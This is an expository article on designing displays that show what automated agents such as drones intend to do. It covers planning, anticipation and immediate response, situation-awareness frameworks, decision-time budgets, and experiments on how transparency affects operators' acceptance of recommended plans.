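# Designing displays of what an automated agent intends to do: planning, anticipation and immediate response

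## What intent displays are and the three tasks they serve

An intent display is any visual, auditory or tactile signal from which a person can learn what an automated agent is going to do. An agent here is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human command, such as a drone, a self-driving car, a factory robot or a software assistant that books travel. The display may be a route on a map, a vibration in a worker's wristband, a spoken sentence, or an arrow beside the word "AVOID". People who supervise agents, or merely stand near them, have to fit their own decisions around the agents' actions, and intent displays are meant to make that possible.

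One operator can need very different displays from the same agent. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is about to search a flooded valley. Before launch, its planning software proposes a route, and the operator has ten minutes to judge whether it covers the houses along the river and leaves enough fuel for the return. A map of the whole route with a fuel forecast suits that task. An hour later, the aircraft is searching, the operator is also watching two others, and most of the route map is no longer useful. A cue that the aircraft will leave the river and turn north in half a minute would now help more. Then a helicopter appears on a converging course, and the software selects a steep climb to the left. The operator has perhaps four seconds to block the climb or let it happen, which is too little time to read a fuel forecast.

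### Intent, status and explanation

Pilots of the first computerised airliners used to ask what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, and what it would do next. Only the last question is about intent. A status display addresses the first by showing speed, fuel, position or the active mode, and an explanation given after the action addresses the second.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies committee's review for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes a similar distinction. It uses "display transparency" for a real-time understanding of what an AI system is doing, and "explainability" for backward-looking information about the logic behind the system's actions or recommendations. The committee thought that in fast-moving settings, explanations mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time, while the current decision depends on the live display. An intent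 display is narrower than display transparency, which also includes the system's current status.

The categories mix on a real screen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell for showing an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its radio link. A red X marks where contact ended, which is status. A dashed line with another X leads to the destination the vehicle was heading for. A new dashed line with an arrow shows where its programming sends it when the link fails, and a solid circle marks where it will go once the link returns. Without the second X, the operator would see a stale intent, meaning a displayed intention that the agent has already changed or abandoned.

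An intent display can also include the agent's reasons, provided it shows them before the agent acts. If a planner shows that it rejected the shortest route because of a no-fly zone, the operator can use that reason to judge the flight before it begins.

### Planning, anticipation and immediate response

Two intervals distinguish the operator's three jobs in the flooded valley. Lead time runs from the display of an intended action to the start of that action. The decision window is the time in which a person's response can still change the outcome. The two can differ, since an operator may be able to abort a climb after it has started but cannot recall a parcel once the drone has released it.

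Planning is the task of judging, changing or approving a course of action before the agent begins it. The operator has minutes or longer to decide whether the agent should do this or something else. Chen and colleagues describe how this judgement can go wrong. Misuse is accepting the agent's advice when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting it when it is right. In a less familiar error, the operator correctly sees that the plan is bad but replaces it with another bad plan. A planning error affects every later step, though the operator often has time to catch it.

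Near-term anticipation is the task of predicting the agent's next action, seconds to minutes ahead, while it works, and judging whether that action requires a response. Very often the right response is to do nothing. A person who predicts badly is surprised, steps in too late, or interrupts an agent that was doing fine. Each error may do little harm, but the occasions for it recur all day, and a display that demands attention every time distracts the person from other work.

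Immediate response is the task of acting, or deciding to let the agent act, within seconds, and there is seldom a second attempt. Hesitating or cancelling a manoeuvre that would have worked can be as harmful as making a wrong move. Operators also respond to the absence of warnings. Chen and colleagues, following Meyer and co-workers, distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning. An operator can be right to comply with every alarm but wrong to assume that it is safe when there is none.

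The person's task determines which of these applies, regardless of the agent or the display medium. If a plan reaches the operator five seconds before it starts, the operator can only approve or reject it, so the task is no longer planning in any useful sense.

The National Academies' committee recorded a disagreement among specialists about how much information about an agent to show people while they are acting. Some argue that live displays will become more necessary because operators' understanding will fall behind systems that keep learning. Others reply that people in demanding military settings have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so they must get the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee left the question to research on specific kinds of operation. Both positions could be right for different decision windows,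 because the overload objection is strongest for immediate response and hardly applies to a plan with ten minutes to spare.

### Situation awareness

Most work on intent displays starts from situation awareness, which is what a person knows about a changing situation. The standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, distinguishes three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The drone operator perceives a helicopter symbol on the screen, comprehends that its track converges with the drone's, and projects that the two will meet unless one of them turns.

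Intent displays mainly serve projection. An operator can follow an aircraft's position perfectly and still not know that it will turn at the next bend, because the turn so far exists only in the software.

Transparency is a property of the interface, and it does not guarantee that the person using the interface has situation awareness. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, explaining that what a person ends up knowing also depends on timing, the sensory channel, where their attention is and what else the task demands. Designers therefore have to measure situation awareness in people, because they cannot establish it by inspecting the screen.

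### Three frameworks for sorting intentions

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, applies Endsley's three-part structure to the interface. Chen and her colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots and uncrewed vehicles. Level 1 shows the operator the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the predictions.

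The paper gives example designs for each level. For level 1, it cites FLEX-IT, a prototype control station that shows a possible route on the map as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms it. For level 2, it uses another idea from Kilgore and Voshell, in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach the target and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment fits the mission. An operator can then see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle. For level 3, wide margins around a projected path can indicate that the vehicle may not follow it exactly.

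In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before. The SAT levels are instead different aspects of what an interface can show, so a designer may skip one. Chen and colleagues suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. That is a plausible conjecture about immediate response, but their 2014 report offers no experiment to support it. They present a model with design examples and call for other researchers to compare interfaces empirically. Some researchers later did so for the review of plans.

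In her work on human action, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie classifies intentions differently. A distal intention, the most abstract kind, concerns a long-term or complex goal. It can end deliberation about what to do and start deliberation about how to do it. A proximal intention ties the action to the present situation as the person perceives it. A motor intention specifies the movement itself and guides it in real time. For example, a driver may intend to visit a friend (distal), to turn onto this street now (proximal), and to rotate the steering wheel by a certain amount (motor).

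Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that designers communicate a machine's intentions at whichever of these levels the interaction requires. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether machines form intentions at all, but they rely only on the weaker claims that some internal states of artificial systems share some properties of low-level intentions and that people readily interpret machines as if they had goals. Display designers need only treat an agent's intention as the course of action its software has selected but not yet completed.

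Pagliari and colleagues are mainly concerned with the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Automation often weakens that feeling in the people who supervise it. They cite an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues as evidence that displays can restore some of it. In the experiment, the word "AVOID", an arrow and a mark on a circle showed the direction the system had selected. These messages increased participants' sense of control and their acceptance of the system. Pagliari and colleagues say the messages communicated a proximal intention. They leave testing whether displays of distal intentions help to future experiments, so the part of their proposal most relevant to planning is untested.

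A feeling of control is also a limited measure of success, because an operator who feels in control and accepts the system may still approve a bad plan. Pagliari and colleagues concede that the feeling can be illusory, but they defend some illusion because it may keep operators engaged.

In the third framework, Li and colleagues place every intent message in a space with three axes: transparency (what the agent reveals), the sensory channel, and the task's level of abstraction, which they tie to the question of when to communicate. Operational messages concern immediate, concrete actions, such as grasping an object. Tactical messages concern short sequences, such as the next segment of a path or the order of assembly steps. Strategic messages concern long-term goals and the reasoning that directs the whole task.

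Li and colleagues give three invented scenarios. In the operational one, a delivery drone beeps at intervals as it descends into a yard, to alert people nearby. In the tactical one, a factory robot finishes aligning a part and sends a vibration to a device the worker wears, to signal that joint drilling can begin. In the strategic one, a car displays two routes to the airport, with times and costs, before the trip starts. The framework can help a designer list options and notice gaps, but the paper mentions pilot deployments without reporting any user data, so it cannot show that a vibration works better than a light.

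### How the frameworks fit the tasks

None of the three frameworks took the decision window as its organising principle, and the correspondence in this table is approximate.

| Task | SAT content (Chen and colleagues) | Type of intention (Pacherie) | Abstraction (Li and colleagues) | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposed actions, reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty | Distal | Strategic | A plan also contains concrete steps, and one bad step can sink it |
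| Near-term anticipation | Proposed next action, with its outcome where that matters | Proximal | Tactical or operational | "Next" may mean the next movement or the next subtask |
| Immediate response | Proposed action and projected outcome | Proximal, seldom motor | Operational | Urgent information need not be fine-grained |

For immediate response, in the bottom row, the operator can use a proximal intention together with its purpose, such as "climbing left, to avoid the helicopter". Readers are most likely to misread this row, by matching the fastest task with motor intentions, the lowest level. A motor intention is a continuous specification of movement, which for the drone would be a stream of control-surface angles that no operator could use in four seconds. Pagliari and colleagues associate motor intentions with a different use, in which people control a robotic hand through a brain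 interface and come to feel that it is part of their body. They regard that feeling as irrelevant to supervising a system that makes its own decisions.

A highly abstract change can also be urgent. When the radio link fails, a drone may abandon its search and head for home. This is a strategic change in Li and colleagues' terms, yet the operator may have only moments to respond. SAT's levels don't distinguish actions by how soon they will happen, so a route for tomorrow morning and a swerve two seconds away are both proposed actions at level 1.

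### "Level 1" means different things to different authors

A more practical difficulty is that sources assign different content to the same transparency level. Li and colleagues also derive three levels from Endsley, but their level 1 holds only current states, such as sensor readings and operational status. They move goals up to level 2, alongside constraints and decision logic, and planned actions to level 3, alongside predicted outcomes. The National Academies also place planned actions at the third level, under predictability.

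*Designing Intent* (Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier position paper from an overlapping group, falls between the two schemes. Its first level includes what the system "currently perceives or intends". The paper classes a light that flashes because a robot is about to move its drill as level 1 and the spoken sentence "I will now assemble the left panel" as level 3, although both announce what the robot is going to do.

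| Content on display | Chen and colleagues | Chiossi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current goals | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasons and constraints | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Planned actions | 1 | 1 if imminent, 3 if further off | 3 |
| Predicted outcomes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Advice to "show level 1" is therefore ambiguous about whether a display must include intent. A drone interface that meets level 1 of the SAT model shows where the aircraft is going, but one that meets Li and colleagues' level 1 can show only position and battery charge.

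The confusion also affects the timing advice. Li and colleagues recommend delivering level 1 cues within milliseconds of an impending action and holding level 3 messages until the person has a lull. But their example of level 3 is a cleaning robot that projects its path onto the floor. If a designer applied the rule literally, the robot might well have gone past the person before it showed its path. The advice suits long-range plans but not the next two metres of movement, and the level number doesn't distinguish between them. Designers can avoid this problem by specifying the content and its lead time, such as "the next turn, shown ten seconds before it starts".

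## Working out what people need to know, and how long they have

Before drawing any screens, a design team should list the decisions a person may have to make about the agent, derive the information each decision requires, and work out how long the person has. The team should then assign each decision to planning, near-term anticipation or immediate response. For example, to specify that a display shows the next turn ten seconds before it starts, a designer must already know that someone will do something about the turn and can do it in ten seconds.

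### Listing the decisions

The operator of the drone over the flooded valley has to decide whether to approve the search route, whether to move another drone out of the way when this one turns north, and whether to stop the climb away from the helicopter. If the drone also carries a life jacket that it can drop to someone on a roof, the operator has to decide whether to stop the drop as well.

Leaving the agent alone is also a decision, because the operator needs information to do it safely. If the operator has no control that could stop the drop, there is no decision to support, and the fault is in the drone rather than its display. The person on the roof needs a separate list because they can move aside but cannot cancel anything.

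### From goals to information

Goal-directed task analysis is a way to work out what information people need by asking experts what they are trying to achieve. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a guide to the method by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley. The analyst reads up on the job, interviews experts one at a time for two hours at most, and drafts a tree of goals. The overall goal is at the top, typically with three to six main goals below it and subgoals below those. Each subgoal leads to decisions, which the analyst writes as questions. The information needed to answer each question is listed under it, sorted by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A whole tree tends to overwhelm the experts, so the analyst takes one branch at a time back to them, revises it and repeats the process.

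Jones and Endsley insist on listing the information people would ideally have, even if no current technology can supply it. They also keep tasks out of the goal tree, because tasks change with the equipment and goals mostly don't. Experts often name raw data, such as altitude, and the analyst then has to ask what they use it for. They may want to know how far the aircraft has strayed from its assigned height, or how close it is to the ground. An altitude figure alone leaves the pilot to work out both.

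Under the guide's rules, a yes-or-no question does not usually count as a decision, because it doesn't reveal what the person has to think about. This rule needs care with intent displays, where the operator's final choice is often whether to stop the drop or allow it. Even the guide's own sample chart contains a yes-or-no question, "Can I safely deploy my assets?" The analyst can solve this by writing down the question behind the choice, such as "What will happen to the people on the roof if the drop goes ahead, and what if it doesn't?"

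For *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) interviewed eight marine pilots, with nearly 14 years' experience on average, about docking at one awkward wharf on the Saint Lawrence River. The analysis identified 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 information requirements, of which 80 concerned perception, 26 comprehension and 10 projection. To turn the ship into the basin, for instance, a pilot needs to know the force of the wind and current (perception), their effect on the ship's drift (comprehension), and the ship's expected position and speed in the turn (projection).

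An intent display would mainly help with the ten projection items, although the number of items doesn't show how important they are. The pilots described a ship that they direct themselves, so if software took over the docking, the team would have to add decisions that no pilot mentioned, such as whether to interrupt a turn the software had begun. Pandemic restrictions ruled out direct observation, so Haffaci and colleagues relied on what the pilots could remember and put into words with the help of a video of the docking.

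### From purposes to parts

Interviews work less well when nobody has done the job before, or when something happens that no expert foresaw. Work domain analysis starts from the system and its surroundings, and describes what they are for and what limits them. Its main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. A designer can move down a level to see how the system achieves something, or up a level to see why a part matters. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* describes an analysis in the same tradition, intended for new process-control plants with no close equivalent.

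Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) use a five-level hierarchy in *Work Domain Analysis*. They wrote the manual partly because the method was hard to learn. Few people used it unless they had helped develop it or could apprentice with an expert, and analysts defined the levels differently. The manual's procedure has nine steps, which begin with setting the purpose and boundaries of the analysis, continue through three drafts of the hierarchy, and end with validation.

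*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center used an abstraction hierarchy to design a display for fighter pilots who will command several drones from the cockpit. Planning software proposes a mission plan, and the pilot supervises it, changes it or chooses between alternatives. The researchers worked with military pilots to identify the properties that describe such a plan. The table shows their hierarchy beside an invented one for the search drone.

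| Level (Naikar and colleagues) | Search drone (invented) | Fighter mission plan (Ernst and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Find people stranded by the flood | Expected success of the mission |
| Values and priority measures | Area covered, against risk of losing the drone | Compliance with objectives, and level of risk |
| Purpose-related functions | Searching, avoiding other aircraft, keeping radio contact | Tasking, timing and resource efficiency; risk to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces; risk of mishap |
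| Object-related processes | Battery drain, camera range | Flight and weapon performance |
| Physical objects | Battery, camera, river, houses | Engines, hydraulics, weapons |

The fighter display always shows the top three levels, and the pilot clicks to see the other two. In the worked example, a plan has 60% compliance with the mission's objectives, 80% risk and an expected success rate of 40%. Red icons mark the danger to the drones and a problem with tasking, and a yellow icon marks a moderate problem with resources. A pilot who sees the 40% can therefore trace its causes. When the software offers other plans, it shows the same bars and icons for each, side by side.

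The example also shows a gap in the specification. Ernst and colleagues describe overall success as the sum of the two measures below it, but 60 and 80 add up to 140, not 40. Averaging the 60% compliance with the 20% left after subtracting the risk from 100 is one way to get 40, but they don't give this formula. Such an average would be a score, and a pilot would be wrong to read it as a 40% chance of success. A requirement only to "show the success rate" would allow a designer to display a score that pilots could misread in this way.

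The evaluation so far has been light. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports a first workshop with German Air Force pilots, with a simulator test still to come. The pilots found that the bars and icons made sense but thought the risk information too detailed. They wanted to see the drones' tasks on a map rather than in a text schedule, and to adjust plans near the top of the hierarchy, for example by changing the acceptable risk. Although pilots had helped build the hierarchy, those at the workshop objected to how much of it was on the screen. Even after a sound analysis of what matters, designers still have to work out what to display.

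The list needs trimming in any case. van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath, in *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, treat the awareness a person requires as a subset of their information needs, and that subset depends on the system and the individual as well as on goals and tasks. Limited time is an obvious reason to trim, but neither method shows how much time people have. Jones and Endsley deliberately leave sequence and priority out of the goal tree, and the fighter-display papers do not report how long a pilot has to choose a plan.

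### The time budget

Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, note that the requirements for a display depend on time constraints as well as on depth of information. A simple inequality makes the time constraint explicit:

**time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to act < decision window**

The machine's delay in responding determines how late a person can act. Haffaci and colleagues mention that a ship can take up to 30 minutes to stop completely. A pilot who may need the ship stopped by noon must therefore give the order by 11:30, so a warning displayed at 11:45 would come too late, however clear it was.

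In an example with invented figures, the display announces the life-jacket drop 12 seconds before release, after which nobody can call the jacket back. If the operator needs 2 seconds to notice the message, 3 to decide and 2 to press the stop button, 5 seconds remain for reading. At 4 words a second, a 20-word message would take all 5 seconds, and the operator has to finish in less than 12 seconds, so the message can have at most 19 words.

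These figures all vary. An operator watching two other drones will notice a message later than one who is waiting for it. Four words a second is a plausible reading speed for plain prose, but not for unfamiliar abbreviations. Researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car, but those times are a poor guide for drone operators, so the team has to time its own users at their normal workload.

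Deciding is the hardest component to estimate because it changes with time pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review research suggesting that people under time pressure settle for less evidence, so they decide faster and may be wrong more often. Their attention also narrows to whatever stands out most, although experienced people often have rules of thumb that still work well. Operators may therefore meet the time limit in a test but make worse decisions, so the team should record accuracy as well as time.

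A common error is to use average times in the inequality. Suppose the 2, 3 and 2 seconds are averages, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Suppose also that reading time has a standard deviation of a fifth of its average, and that all the times are normally distributed. With the 19-word message, the average total of 11.75 seconds satisfies the inequality, but more than 40% of responses would come too late.

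To get 95% of responses inside the window, the team has to add 1.645 standard deviations to the average total. If the four delays are independent, their variations partly cancel out and 11 words fit. If the people who are slow to notice are equally slow at everything else, the long delays occur together and only 5 words fit, such as "Dropping life jacket, person below". The actual limit is probably between the two, but response times tend to have a long tail of very slow ones, so the shorter message is safer. One response in twenty would still arrive too late, so the team may want a stricter limit for a drop that could injure someone.

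The operator has only four seconds to respond to the drone's climb away from the helicopter, but would need seven to notice, decide and act, not counting time to read the message. Better wording can't close that gap. The team could warn the operator earlier, put the stop button under their thumb, or have them decide before launch when the drone may climb without approval.

### Assigning each decision to a task

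The decision window settles most assignments, because planning allows minutes and an immediate response only seconds. Near-term anticipation covers most of what lies between.

A second check is what kind of thinking the information has to support. In *Integrating Rasmussen's SRK Taxonomy in a Future Fighter Cockpit Design Process*, Neubauer, Schwerd and Schulte (2024) ran a goal-directed task analysis with three German fighter pilots, then sorted the information by Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. They put a drone's speed, weapon status and current task in its map symbol to support skilled, nearly automatic reactions. A small panel supports actions that follow a known rule, and a full page of details supports reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

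The pilots liked the design, except that the panel got in the way when they engaged targets behind it on the map. The evidence is thin, since only three pilots took part in the online evaluation and the task analysis rested on a single round of interviews that no expert checked. The sorting is still useful for spotting decisions that need reasoning from scratch but have a window of seconds. The team should move these decisions to the planning stage or train people in a rule, because a faster display will not make the reasoning faster. Neerincx and colleagues likewise recommend planning in advance when people can intervene.

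### The requirements table

For the search drone, the four steps produce a table like this one, in which all the figures are invented.

| Decision | Information needed | Decision window | Task | Limit on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, change or reject the search route | Houses covered, fuel left on return, reasons for detours | 10 minutes | Planning | Room for a map and a forecast |
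| Move another drone out of the way | Direction and time of the next turn, and whether the paths cross | 30 seconds | Near-term anticipation | Readable in a glance between other jobs |
| Stop the life-jacket drop | Where the jacket will land and who is there | 12 seconds | Immediate response | 5 words, or a picture that takes no longer to read |
| Stop the avoidance climb | Direction and purpose of the climb | 4 seconds | Immediate response, if the operator can manage it at all | No sentence to read; rule agreed before launch |

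The other common mistake is to start from the second column and fill it with whatever the agent can already report. The drone's software can supply the battery voltage, mode and next waypoint number, and all three can end up on the screen without helping anyone decide about the drop. An item with no decision beside it should come out of the table. An item that people need for a decision but the drone cannot supply, such as whether someone is standing under the drop, should stay in the table as a gap for the engineers to close.

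Even careful analysts can list sources of information instead of what people need to know. When Haffaci and colleagues list what a pilot needs to know to choose where the ship should start its turn, the entries are looking around, the electronic chart and reports from the officer at the bow. Software that docks the ship could satisfy that list by displaying the chart, without showing the pilot where the ship was going to turn.

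## Displays for reviewing and approving a plan

In the ten minutes before launch, the search drone's operator has to check that the proposed route meets its goal of searching every house along the river before dark. They also have to look for constraint violations, such as returning with less than the required 20% of fuel or crossing the rescue helicopters' corridor while it is in use. A plan that passes both checks may still be worse than another, so the operator needs a way to compare alternatives. They may also want to change the plan, perhaps to search a hamlet first because the water there is rising fastest.

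An operator reviewing a plan needs more than a line showing the route. To check coverage, they have to see the houses that the route misses. To find a violation, they need the limit beside the predicted value, and to compare two plans they need the same measures for both. After a change, the software has to recalculate everything the change affects, since an early detour to the hamlet might leave too little fuel for the reserve an hour later.

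### What each format shows and hides

Experiments with uncrewed vehicles have mostly varied how much a display explains and have seldom compared basic formats. The arguments for each format are therefore based mainly on what it can represent.

A route on a map shows where the drone will go, which houses it will pass and how close it will come to hazards, but not when. If the helicopter corridor closes at 15:00, a route that crosses it at 14:50 looks the same as one that crosses it at 15:10. Two drones' routes may cross on the map even though the drones pass that point an hour apart. Clock times along the route help, as does a slider that shows each drone's predicted position at a chosen time.

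A Gantt chart is a timeline with a row for each vehicle or task and a bar from the start of each action to its finish. It makes waiting, overlaps and missed deadlines easy to find, but it doesn't show where anything happens. It can also hide dependencies. If drone B's bar begins where drone A's ends, B may need A's radio relay, or the timing may be a coincidence. The operator has to know which before delaying A by ten minutes, so the chart needs an arrow wherever one action depends on another.

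An ordered list can state each step exactly, with its conditions, and gives the operator an obvious place to delete or move one. It is poor at showing simultaneous actions, and readers of a long list can lose track of the plan's overall structure. Lists are still worth considering. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2016) cites a study by Law and colleagues in which people preferred a visual display but made better decisions with a text version of the same information.

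A side-by-side comparison shows what the operator gives up by choosing one plan over another. Route A might cover all 50 houses and return with 21% of its fuel, while route B covers 46 and returns with 35%. If the software combines these into a single score, the operator can no longer see that the choice is between covering four more houses and keeping a larger safety margin. The comparison also omits any plan the software didn't generate. Its orientation may matter too, since Tintarev and Masthoff report that, in work by Conati and colleagues, people with low visual working memory answered more questions correctly when a complex chart was horizontal.

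Stated assumptions show what must be true for the plan to work, such as a headwind below 30 km/h or a bridge still standing. The operator may know that one of them is false, for example because the bridge collapsed this morning. A bare list gives trivial and critical assumptions the same prominence, so it helps to add how far each one can be off before the plan fails, for example "above 30 km/h, fuel on return falls below 20%".

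A range shows how far an outcome might depart from its forecast. If the drone must return with at least 20% fuel, a range of 14% to 34% shows that it may fall short, which a single forecast of 24% would not. The operator also needs to know how often the true figure falls inside the range, which could be nine times in ten or only half the time. A range doesn't show why the outcome is uncertain, and ranges for separate steps can mislead people who treat them as independent, since the headwind that slows the first leg may also slow the third.

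No single format supports all four jobs. A designer can link several formats, so that selecting a step in the list also marks it on the map and the timeline, but the operator then has to remember more while looking from one to another.

### Large plans and working memory

Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments on whether the way a plan is presented can reduce the demands on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In three of them, participants memorised eight words, answered questions about a plan they could still consult, and then tried to recall the words in order. The words stood in for the other work an operator has to keep track of.

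One experiment tested whether dividing a long plan into collapsible sections helps readers. Sixty-six people recruited online read a 125-step text plan for delivering goods by truck and plane. Some saw the steps grouped under summary labels, and some had to click to expand the plan. Neither feature helped. People who could see the whole plan from the start answered about 5.2 of six questions correctly, compared with about 4.6 for those who had to click, but this difference was not statistically significant.

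Another study used a diagram of a delivery plan, with steps running from left to right and a lane for each location. Some of the 67 participants saw the plain diagram. Others could select an item, such as a guitar, and the software either highlighted every step involved in delivering it or hid all the other steps. Participants answered questions like those an operator might ask, such as which vehicle's breakdown would leave the fewest objects delivered. Average scores out of ten were 5.7 for the plain diagram, 6.4 with highlighting and 5.8 with the other steps hidden. These scores are not reliably different, and all are low, because nine of the questions had two possible answers and one had three, so guessing alone would have earned 4.8.

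Tintarev and Masthoff then adjusted for digit span, the longest number a participant could repeat from memory, and highlighting came out ahead of the plain diagram by 6.55 to 5.23. They concluded that highlighting is less effective for people with poorer memory, but their own coefficients imply the opposite. In their model, the number of extra correct answers due to highlighting is

**8.44 − 1.14 × digit span**

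A person who can repeat five digits would gain 2.7 answers, and one who can repeat eight would lose 0.7. This finding is tentative because it came from an analysis done after the planned comparison failed. A later laboratory experiment with 67 people, a simpler diagram and more training did not reproduce it. That experiment measured participants' visual memory instead of the number of digits they could repeat, and their memory predicted their scores better than the type of display did.

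The clearest effect came from a test with small plans, in which 35 students judged whether statements about the plan were true. They typically answered in about 2.6 seconds when the software highlighted the relevant steps, compared with 3.0 seconds without highlighting. When it highlighted the wrong steps, the error rate was 8% instead of 5%. Participants made most of their errors on true statements when the steps that confirmed them were not highlighted. Tintarev and Masthoff infer that people had learned to rely on the highlighting. Operators may therefore overlook important steps that planning software fails to highlight.

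### Experiments on recommended plans

Much of the evidence on plan approval comes from simulations in which software recommends an uncrewed vehicle for a mission, and a participant either accepts the recommendation or chooses the alternative. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 such missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them. Each mission gave these three measures different weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain or another condition on a vehicle's path could raise or lower its figures. The software, called the Recommender, labelled its choice Plan A and was right on 75% of missions.

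For half the missions, participants could see how heavily the Recommender weighted each measure. For the other half, the display also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure. This fuller display had three bar charts showing how the Recommender had calculated the scores, including the conditions it had counted and the amounts it had added or subtracted. In the SAT model, the simpler display gave level 1 information and the fuller one gave all three levels.

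With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the right advice, by between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. They made correct decisions faster, found the work easier, and gave the system higher ratings for trust and usability. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

Earlier experiments had also mostly favoured transparency. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had each participant use three levels of transparency with an agent that offered a top recommendation and a second choice for every mission. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, this experiment and one by Stowers and colleagues (2020) found that greater transparency helped people use the advice more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Both experiments also told participants about uncertain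 conditions, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed, which could help people accept correct advice. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding information about uncertainty to an interface did not increase trust further.

An experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) is the exception among the studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review. With greater transparency, participants rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each block of missions, and found that the effect of transparency depended on what people expected. When reliability was low, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice and made them less likely to dismiss right advice. When reliability was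 high, people kept accepting wrong advice even with greater transparency, perhaps because they saw little need to study the reasons.

These results come from simplified conditions. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants had no other task, and they learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. Few operators find out so quickly. How much people rely on advice also depends on the risk attached to the decision, and the participants were students working for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, so they had little at stake.

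### Why reasons can leave errors in place

Displaying the reasons for a recommendation can improve accuracy without reducing wrong approvals. Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, 75 of them right. Given only the recommendation, the operator accepts 60 of the right plans and 10 of the wrong ones. When the display adds the reasons, the operator accepts 68 of the right plans and still accepts 10 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 83, and so does sensitivity, the usual measure of how well someone tells right from wrong. The operator has also become more inclined to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants followed this pattern. Bhaskara and colleagues' participants did worse because they also accepted more of the wrong advice.

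The bar charts in the 2024 experiment may explain the result. When the Recommender was right, participants could use the charts to confirm its advice without doing the arithmetic themselves. When it had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the chart lacked a rain symbol and showed a wrong score that looked as precise as any other, and a green border might mark the wrong vehicle as better. To catch the mistake, participants had to compare the chart with the map and notice that the rain was missing. Even then, they could not simply reject the plan, because one in ten of the right recommendations also contained an error, too small to change the answer.

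In the flood search, the software could do part of this comparison itself. If the weather service reports rain on the route and the planner has not accounted for it, the display could show "Rain at the north bend: not included in fuel forecast". The operator would then see a message instead of having to notice that a symbol is missing. This works only when another source has the missing fact, and none of these experiments tested it.

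### Reasons and extra detail in a convoy task

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that seeing an agent's reasons can help people reject its bad advice. In their first experiment, 60 participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone, while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. Over three missions of about half an hour each, an agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 detours around hazards marked on the map. Participants should have rejected six of them, because the commander's messages showed that the original route was safe. Once a participant acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they decided.

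Three groups of 20 received different messages from RoboLeader. One group saw only the proposed detour. A second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the detour, the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information (for example, one, four or six hours).

| Message | Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust score, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
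| Proposal only | 3.25 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
| Proposal and reason | 1.14 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Proposal, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.70 | 61.60 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, and adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. The differences in total correct decisions were less certain. The advantage of giving a reason narrowly missed statistical significance, and the drop in the third group was well short of it.

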